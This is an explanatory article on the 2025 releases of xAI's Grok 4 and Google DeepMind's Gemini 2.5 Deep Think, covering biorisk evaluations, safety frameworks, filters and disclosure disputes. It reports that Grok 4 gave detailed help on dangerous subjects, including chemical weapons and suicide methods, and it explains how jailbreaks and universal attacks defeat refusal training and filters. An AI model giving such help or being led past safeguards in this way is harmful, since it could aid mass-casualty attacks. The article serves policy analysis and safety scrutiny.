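# How Google DeepMind and xAI released AI models with possible bioweapons capability, and the criticism of weaker safeguards

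## What AI companies had promised about bioweapons risk by July 2025

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, learn a great deal of biology from the scientific papers and online discussions in their training data. In 2025, some developers began to warn that their strongest models might help people with little training make a biological weapon. A model is biorisk-capable if its developer says it could substantially help someone do this, or cannot rule that out. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to decide what protections it needs and how much to publish about them.

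Two releases in the summer of 2025 turned those decisions into a public dispute. In July, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (also called a model card or system card), which contains the developer's safety tests of a model. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that the model had reached a warning level for help with such weapons. Both companies had already made public promises about safety, and their competitors Anthropic and OpenAI provided a standard of comparison that summer.

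### How a model could help, and how companies test for it

Companies assess biological weapons together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), but biology gets most of the attention. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get. Anthropic still thinks an AI-assisted attack is unlikely but could have a very large impact.

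A model could sort reliable information from the contradictory material on the internet, work out which steps a project needs and in what order, and help solve problems in the laboratory, where experiments often fail for reasons that no published protocol mentions. A good enough model might look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a website cannot do. The important measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its text looks alarming.

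The cheapest tests are sets of questions, and the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote to cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and several models had scored higher by early 2025. More realistic tests measure how much a model helps people complete a task. Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

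But a written plan is a long way from a working experiment, and two later trials give some idea of how far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working through tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from the summer of 2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could not detect a modest effect. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most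 helpful resource.

Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using models from the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that the models alone often did even better. A high test score is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but only indirect evidence of what a novice could make with its help.

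Nobody had these results in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, though even the participants without a model did surprisingly well at the basic tasks.

### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

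Until 2025, developers usually defended a release by arguing that the model lacked the dangerous ability. By this reasoning, if a novice does no better with the model than with a search engine, the model needs no special protection, and anyone who stole it would gain nothing useful for making a weapon. Most of Anthropic's biological tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score establishes that a model falls below the level of concern.

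The alternative is to accept that the model may have the ability and argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing it. This is harder to argue because it depends entirely on how well the safeguards work. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case.

The first safeguard is usually to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get round this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it should refuse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible weapons uses from the models despite their safeguards. Developers therefore add filters, separate systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Since no filter catches everything, they also need monitoring so that staff can find and ban users who keep trying.

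These safeguards run on the company's own computers. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it elsewhere without filters or monitoring, and can probably retrain it to stop refusing. The argument therefore also depends on protecting the weights from theft. It hardly works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that safeguards may be unable to pass the required tests once a developer releases the weights.

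The change of argument also makes the companies' claims harder for outsiders to check. An independent researcher can test a released model on a public set of questions and compare the score with the developer's, but cannot inspect a company's monitoring or its defences against theft, and must rely on what the company chooses to publish about them.

### Anthropic and OpenAI change their argument

Anthropic moved first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety framework, a written policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Models at that threshold need stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

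Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less in the planning trial would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic judged too close to the lower limit to rule out the danger. On two long virology tasks, a score under 50% would have been reassuring and one over 80% a sign of real danger. The model scored 83% and 72% when given five attempts. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

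The main new protection was a filter made of language models that read both the user's messages and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic trained it on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. The filter was meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably get the model to answer question after question, rather than every leak of a dangerous fact, because Anthropic's advisers thought a real attempt would need long, repeated help. Anthropic also used slower monitoring of past conversations, offered rewards to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and planned to repair weaknesses within days or weeks. It admitted that testers had found a few jailbreaks that might work, and said it had found remedies for them.

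Anthropic said it protected its model weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy such a large file. Anthropic said the controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically.

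On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. It promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about weapon-making.

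A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains much the same reasoning as Anthropic's. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but its previous models were already close to being able to, and a series of small improvements could give a model that ability without any single one looking decisive. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in the blog post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called ChatGPT agent the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

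OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research with both peaceful and weapons uses. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biological content and passes any it finds to a second, slower model, which determines whether the user can see the answer. OpenAI reported that the first stage caught 96% of biological content and that the second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set. About a third of what the second stage flagged in that set was harmless. Staff can ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

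OpenAI also published the results of its red-teaming, in which outside experts tried to defeat the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research group, found three partial weaknesses and warned that relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning could create a single point of failure. OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, and counted on bans and quick fixes to limit the damage.

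Outside reviewers were mostly favourable. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence, but asked how well the filters would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet the scientists it planned to give fuller access. The sharper criticism was about the security of the model's weights, which OpenAI described only in general terms. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for High models, and added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim to meet it.

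### Do the tests measure the risk?

Both decisions rested on test results, and the research group Epoch AI doubted that such tests measure the danger. Its paper *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, examined the published biological tests of eight developers. Models were reaching top scores on the public question sets so quickly that the sets could no longer be used to distinguish worrying models from harmless ones. Epoch AI considered a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous.

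The private tests were also hard to interpret because the companies published so little about them. Epoch AI gave the example of Anthropic's planning trial. If people without the model score 25%, a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether its scale went that high. Some secrecy about weapons is sensible, but this detail would hardly help an attacker, and a company has an incentive to test gently if a bad result means delay and expense. The tests also did not cover manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which sceptics consider the most important obstacles.

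Epoch AI nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests left a plausible danger that nobody could rule out. That seems right, and the 2026 laboratory trial does not overturn it, because a result compatible with anything from slight harm to a 2.6-fold gain does not prove safety. The trial does mean that "cannot rule out" is weak evidence of actual danger, and a company with fewer or easier tests may never have to reach that finding. Epoch AI found ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and none for xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

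### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In two sets of voluntary commitments, the companies had promised to publish this kind of information. The Biden administration announced the first set in July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, names the seven companies that made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to test for biological risks, protect unreleased model weights, and publish a report on every significant new model within scope. The report should include tests of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. Only models more powerful overall than any already on the market are within scope, and the text sets no deadline for the report.

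The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, a co-host, announced that 16 companies had agreed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and, this time, xAI among them. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to tell the public how they carried out their safety work, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

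By the spring of 2025, companies were keeping these promises unevenly. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it is hard to argue that the 2023 commitments did not cover it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google had still not published a safety report on 9 April. Google DeepMind told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had seen the model. The report appeared later and, by Epoch AI's count, included five biological tests. OpenAI had also published its safety report on Deep Research weeks after launching the product.

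On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report and apparently no plan to write one. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025), which summarised reporting by the news site TechCrunch. This differs from Google's lapse, and may not be a lapse at all, because the 2023 text exempts models below the frontier. However, the text leaves each company to judge where its own model stands. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to impose clear transparency requirements if companies kept falling short of their voluntary promises.

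xAI had promised less than either of them. It took no part in the 2023 commitments, with their detailed list of what a report on each new model should contain, and was bound only by what it had signed in Seoul.

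## July and August 2025: Grok 4, its critics and xAI's late safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The next day Willison (2025), an independent software developer who writes about language models, noted that it had come out without a safety report. xAI had no finished safety framework either, only a draft from February. In that draft, xAI (2025) accepted that AI models without safeguards could make it easier to develop biological weapons, and said that Grok would apply "heightened safeguards" to requests that might lead to large-scale violence. Anyone who wanted to know in July whether Grok 4 had such safeguards had to try the model and see.

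*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) reports that the model gave detailed help on several dangerous subjects when an outside tester tried it on 10 and 11 July. On 15 July the tester added that xAI had since installed simple filters for some of those subjects. The tester did not try the most advanced work on biological weapons, so the results are evidence that Grok 4 seldom refused but give little indication of whether its help would have been good enough to matter.

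Two other scandals surrounded the launch. Grok had just posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, but according to PolitiFact the posts came from Grok 3, the previous version, and xAI had planned the switch to Grok 4 before they appeared. xAI also introduced animated companion characters, including one that played a jealous girlfriend. Both made people doubt how carefully xAI tested its products, but neither is evidence about biological weapons.

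### What Barak and Marks alleged

The best-known criticism came from two researchers at competing companies. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #125* (2025) reproduces almost in full. Barak thought the antisemitic posts were the smallest of the problems. He complained that xAI had published no safety report and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He also wrote that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, since the model offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide. He did not mention biological weapons, although tests for dangerous capabilities normally cover them.

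Barak compared xAI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which at least publish a report with some test results. Even R1, an easily jailbroken model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes needs a jailbreak before it will answer. Barak mainly argued that companies need practice at testing models, publishing the results and monitoring what happens after release, whether or not Grok 4 is dangerous. If they do not get that practice now, he argued, they will be badly prepared for bigger risks.

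Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Marks wondering which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that Marks conceded Google and OpenAI had faults of their own. Marks wrote that, unlike xAI, those companies at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found.

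Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he published no results. As an adviser, he was well placed to know, and he had little money at stake. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore, describes him as an independent adviser with a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a safety report existed or would be published.

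Barak and Marks had an interest in the matter, because their employers were paying for costly new protections and stood to gain if the public came to expect such measures from every company. Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor and said he had hesitated to post for that reason. However, anyone could check their main point by looking at whether xAI had published a report.

### Which allegations hold up

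It had not, and it did not do so for another six weeks. That part of the criticism was simply correct.

Marks's "xAI does not" goes further. It was true in July if it means that xAI had not both tested the model and documented the findings. If it means that xAI did no testing, Hendrycks contradicted it, and nobody has shown that he was wrong. The report that xAI eventually published does not settle whether it tested Grok 4 before release, because the report covers the versions on sale in August and gives no dates for the tests. xAI stated in its next report, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), that it had tested that model before release.

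Barak's doubt about safety training is still hard to resolve. xAI mentions "our safety training" in its August report, but it describes training Grok 4 with human feedback, rewards for verifiable answers and tuning for particular capabilities, and says nothing specific about refusals. It also admits that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes. xAI attributes much of Grok 4's improvement to the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that a company can add in an afternoon, long after training has finished.

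Only four or five leading American companies had the custom that xAI broke, and Google and OpenAI had not followed it very strictly that spring. xAI's case was still worse than theirs. Google had at least said that a report was coming, and OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, whereas xAI describes its models as pushing "the frontier of AI capabilities".

It is less clear that xAI broke a promise. The Seoul text, the only one it had signed, calls for openness about safety work but does not require a report at each launch. It did require a published safety framework by early 2025, though, and a draft that xAI had not yet put into effect hardly counts as one.

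### The biology results

On 20 August, xAI published a final framework and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), its safety report on the model. The report gives results for the version in xAI's consumer apps and the version businesses use through its API, the interface for building Grok into other products. xAI switched off the safeguards for the biology tests to see what the model itself could do.

| Test | Grok 4, API | Grok 4, consumer app | Human experts |
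|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |

On VCT, Grok 4 scored about three times as high as the experts. The comparison is not exact, because the full test includes images and xAI used only the text questions, but this difference can't easily explain such a large gap. BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory procedure. The test's designer adds one mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with some harmless changes. Grok 4 beat experts on this test by only six to nine percentage points. xAI also reported scores of 87% and 88% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, which is the least informative of the three because the model only has to recognise the right answer.

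xAI called this "expert-level" biology and named it as the area of highest concern. It added, reasonably, that a high score means a greater capability to enable weapons development and not necessarily a greater risk. The report contains no trial with human participants, so it offers no estimate of uplift, which Anthropic's planning trial had provided for all its faults.

The first version of the report contained stronger evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a paragraph that xAI later deleted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). According to that paragraph, the UK AI Security Institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. The institute considered other leading models similar in this respect. xAI removed the paragraph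 on 21 or 22 August, for reasons that seem to be unknown outside the company. It did not announce the change and left the report dated 20 August.

Even without that paragraph, Grok 4 was by xAI's own account capable enough to pose a bioweapons risk. xAI wrote in the report that it put bioweapons ahead of other risks because leading models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making them. xAI therefore relied on safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. It concluded that Grok 4 presented a "low risk" of malicious use "with these mitigations", so the conclusion depends on how well the mitigations work.

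### The safeguards and their scores

To test refusals, xAI wrote harmful requests covering many kinds of crime and translated them into several languages, producing thousands of queries. A second model judged whether Grok 4 had refused. Both versions of Grok answered fewer than one in 200 requests (a rounded rate of 0.00). When xAI added known jailbreaks, the rate was at most 0.01.

These very good scores are hard to reconcile with what outsiders had seen in July. xAI had changed the product in the meantime, which partly explains the difference. The choice of requests may also have contributed. All of them showed a clear intention to commit a crime, which a sensible person seeking help with a weapon would hide, and xAI says Grok 4 refuses only when the intention is clear.

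The model refused less often when asked to carry out a task. Without any jailbreak, the API version had an answer rate of 0.14, about one in seven, on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks that require a model to take several steps with software tools. AgentHarm covers many kinds of harm, so this is not a rate for biological weapons, but it shows how much a refusal score can depend on the form of the request.

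For biology, xAI relied mainly on filters that detect dangerous topics whether or not the user reveals a purpose. Its Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which the filters should block detailed help: planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or cause disease, and laboratory methods for working with pathogens. xAI chose these steps with SecureBio and three other expert bodies. When a filter detects one of these topics, the user gets a short refusal.

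This design is sensible and resembles Anthropic's. But xAI published no figures on how well it works, and no equivalent of the filter and red-teaming results that OpenAI had released for ChatGPT agent. Readers therefore cannot tell whether xAI's filters stop nearly all dangerous requests or only the obvious ones.

### One answer in twenty

xAI and SecureBio wrote a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Under its framework, xAI will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. The Grok 4 report gives no score on this set. Its near-zero answer rates come from the broader collection of requests about crime.

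A low average would in any case be weak evidence that a model could resist a determined attacker. Suppose a company tries 100 jailbreaks on each of 10 restricted questions, and only one jailbreak works, but it works every time. The model answers 10 of the 1,000 attempts, and this 1% rate easily passes xAI's test. An attacker trying the same jailbreaks in random order has an even chance of finding the one that works within 50 attempts, and after that the model answers every question. Even if four of the jailbreaks worked every time, the model would still pass, with an average of 4%.

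A second model might also answer 1% of the time, but purely by chance, so that no jailbreak works better than another. An attacker who needed 40 answers would need 4,000 attempts on average, and a company that monitored its users would have a good chance of noticing. The two models therefore offer very different protection despite their identical scores. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks and planned for quick repairs.

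Stein-Perlman makes the same criticism of xAI's rule and adds that xAI does not specify whether the limit applies with jailbreaks or only without them. xAI tried some jailbreaks on its fixed list of requests, but it did not report any red-teaming in which people kept looking for new ways past the safeguards. Stein-Perlman also found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request about making a chemical weapon about a week after the report came out, though it had stopped doing so by early September. One request is a very small test, but a working filter should have blocked it.

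He also found no real plan for detecting and responding to misuse. According to the framework, xAI may cut off users if it learns of an imminent threat. It also monitors how Grok behaves in public on the social network X, but someone planning an attack would presumably use a private conversation.

The rule is also not very binding. xAI may answer restricted requests from customers it trusts, or when the information is easy to find online, and both exceptions are defensible. It goes on to say, however, that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals, without specifying who decides or how large the benefits must be. Its wording on openness is similarly loose: xAI "may publish" certain kinds of information, including test results after major releases. A company could follow this framework to the letter and still launch its next model without a safety report.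 (xAI has since issued a newer one, xAI (2026), dated 30 June 2026.)

The framework also claims, without giving details, that xAI's security is good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Stein-Perlman did not believe it. Within about a week of the claim, the press reported that xAI had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public, and Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. Neither incident proves that a thief could have taken the model weights, but an outsider who can bribe or threaten an employee can get whatever that employee can copy. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI could let an auditor inspect its defences and comment publicly without revealing the details.

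His harshest criticism concerned theft and the danger of losing control of future AI systems. He considered misuse through a company's own service a relatively small problem, partly because attackers can use open-weight models or other services with weak safeguards. On that view, Grok 4's filters matter only to the extent that Grok 4 is more helpful to attackers than the alternatives. This is a fair defence of xAI regarding the actual danger in 2025, but it works less well as a general rule, since every developer could point to the others. xAI did not use this defence and instead claimed that its safeguards worked.

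Microsoft, which had a commercial reason to want the model to do well, also tested it before offering it to business customers. Microsoft reported in its catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), that the model was less aligned than the others it had evaluated and sold directly through Azure, its cloud service. Grok 4 had a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. These findings cover harmful content in general, not biology specifically. Microsoft still sold the model, but advised customers to add Microsoft's content filter and run their own tests before using Grok 4 in a product.

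## August to November 2025: Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its reversal

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, about three weeks after Grok 4. It published the model's safety report the same day, whereas its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had been late that spring. Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines the results, so it takes longer to answer than an ordinary chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, only subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it, with a limited number of requests per day.

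### How an alert leads to a safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set the rules in force at the time. It defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. A model reaches the CCL for biological weapons, called CBRN Uplift Level 1, if it gives someone with few resources enough help with scientific procedures to make them substantially more able to cause mass casualties.

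No test measures that directly. Google therefore runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the CCL. Models improve between rounds of testing, so a model that crosses the threshold might reach the CCL before the next round.

Once a model crosses it, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which an internal body must approve. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may only be to test more often. If the available safeguards are not good enough, Google may hold the model back. A model that has reached the CCL needs a safety case and safeguards aimed at the specific danger, and Google makes it generally available only after an internal body has accepted the safety case. Google makes every decision in this process itself, and bringing in outside testers is optional.

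Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google DeepMind's safety report, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), said that Google needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the CCL. Because Google could not rule this out, it added safeguards and prepared a safety case, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had done. Some press coverage missed the distinction between the alert threshold and the CCL. The Decoder wrote that Deep Think had crossed "a critical threshold" in some areas and could significantly aid people developing weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the definition of the CCL.

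### What the testers found

Google ran its full set of tests because Deep Think differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not reached the CCL. According to the AI Agent Index, an online database of AI systems, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had detailed technical knowledge but could not reliably get a user through the most difficult stages. Google tested Deep Think without the new safeguards to see what the model itself could do.

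Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on three sets of multiple-choice questions written by outside organisations. These included an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the LAB-Bench questions on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and genetic sequences. Google gives high scores on such tests little weight because an attacker would need this knowledge but also much more.

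Experts also graded the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Some were questions a layperson might ask, and others would challenge someone with a PhD and years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and in some fields realistic enough that someone might be able to act on them. But the model did not consistently get through all the "bottleneck" steps, the difficult ones an attack depends on.

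Google said the main reasons for the alert were the red-teaming results and the model's general capabilities. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through a set of attack scenarios, looking at everything a person with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much the model would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but thought the model would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

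The warning therefore rested largely on the opinions of 15 experts. They were well qualified to recognise a dangerous answer, but an expert may fill in a missing detail without noticing, where a novice would get stuck. Google did not publish their estimates, so readers cannot tell what "substantial" meant or how closely the experts agreed.

Independent groups were still testing Deep Think when it launched, and their interim results were mixed. The model was good at breaking down complicated questions, planned better than its predecessors and was sometimes specific enough to be useful, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Those mistakes are an obstacle for the low-resourced attacker in Google's definition, who has no expert to ask.

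### The safeguards and the missing figures

Google's defence relied on the long time it takes to make a weapon. An attacker would need many conversations with the model, and each would give Google another chance to notice. Google used measures in the model and in the system around it to block answers that it thought would materially help an attack. It also limited how often people could use the model. A small daily allowance hinders an attacker who needs thousands of attempts to get past the filters.

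Google also reviewed conversations afterward. An automated system flagged possible misuse, and people, including weapons experts, read the flagged material. In the worst cases, Google could disable the account. Red-teamers kept attacking the safeguards, using both universal jailbreaks and ones that work only for a particular request. Google said it could deploy fixes quickly.

Google protected the model weights at Security Level 2 (SL2) on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It reasoned that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is probably true, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and pass them on.

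Google withheld its threat models, which describe in detail how someone might carry out an attack, and said this was to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, because a threat model identifies the steps where attackers usually fail, and comparing it with the test results would show which of those steps the AI model makes easier.

The reason does not justify withholding figures on the safeguards. Google did not say how many jailbreaks had worked, how long a skilled tester needed to find one, or what share of dangerous requests the safeguards blocked. These figures would hardly help anyone get past a filter, and OpenAI had published some of them two weeks earlier. Very bad figures might attract attackers to the weakest service, but the public would then have even more reason to know. Google probably had the figures, since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published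 that September, lists refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks as examples of the evidence a safety case can use.

Google DeepMind also kept the safety case internal. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch, but outsiders could not check the council's judgment that the argument was sound.

### A newer model and no alert

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the CCL after all. Gemini 3 Pro had not met it either, or even reached the alert threshold.

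The conclusion about Deep Think is consistent with the August report, which left the question open. But Google gave it in a single sentence, without dating the analysis, reporting new results for the model or saying which definition of the CCL it had applied. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is more surprising, because one would expect a newer model to be at least as likely to trigger an alert.

Between the two reports, Google had rewritten the CCL. Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 22 September, seven weeks after Deep Think.

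| CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the model helps with | scientific protocols with peaceful and harmful uses | "reference scenarios" chosen by Google |
| What must result | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

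Both versions compare the model with having no generative AI. The new version is stricter in one respect, since it now counts help to a somewhat better-equipped attacker. The change from ability to expected harm matters much more. Expected harm depends on how much the model helps, but also on how many people would attempt an attack and how many victims there would be.

For illustration, suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. That tenfold increase is surely substantial. The model would add nine expected deaths a year if one person made an attempt every ten years, but 900 if ten people tried every year. Testing the model cannot determine which rate of attempts is closer to the truth, and Google has not published the number at which harm becomes "severe".

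Google says in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than ability alone, but Google admits that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. The old definition was cruder, but testers had a better chance of determining whether a model met it.

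Google also benefited from the change, because a model below the CCL needs no safety case. But the same revision added a new category of risk, harmful manipulation, and Gemini 3 Pro still triggered the alert for cyberattacks under the new rules, so it would be unfair to conclude that Google rewrote the definition to escape the August warning.

### Evidence or a new yardstick?

The knowledge tests cannot explain why the alert went away, because Gemini 3 Pro's scores were at least as worrying as Deep Think's. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think on the DNA cloning questions, and its VCT score did not change significantly.

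The experts' findings did change, from substantial uplift in some parts of an attack in August to "minimal uplift" in November, mostly in the form of saved time. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were accurate, but they contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. Outside testers of its chemical and biological knowledge found that it might save trained users time but was of little use to less trained users and sometimes made them worse off.

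One possible reason for the reversal is that, for the November tests, Google gave its experts a short summary of what an attacker could find at each stage with only the internet. A clear baseline can correct an exaggerated first impression. Another possible reason is that the models differ in design. Deep Think spends extra computing time on each answer, and its real successor was Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google was still testing for safety when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

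Google could easily have shown how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from the new alert threshold by reporting both models' results against both thresholds. Instead, it reported Deep Think's result only against the old threshold and Gemini 3 Pro's only against the new one. Google attributes the change partly to its updated framework, which it says is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Most likely, the new evidence made Google less worried about the CCL, and the new definition was a large part of why the alert was removed.

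Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Gemini 3*. He did not think the model posed a catastrophic danger, but found the report "highly frustrating" because Google withheld so many results. On CBRN weapons, he objected that Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by working in a laboratory. He argued that even if this lack protects the public now, Google has no good plan for noticing when it no longer does.

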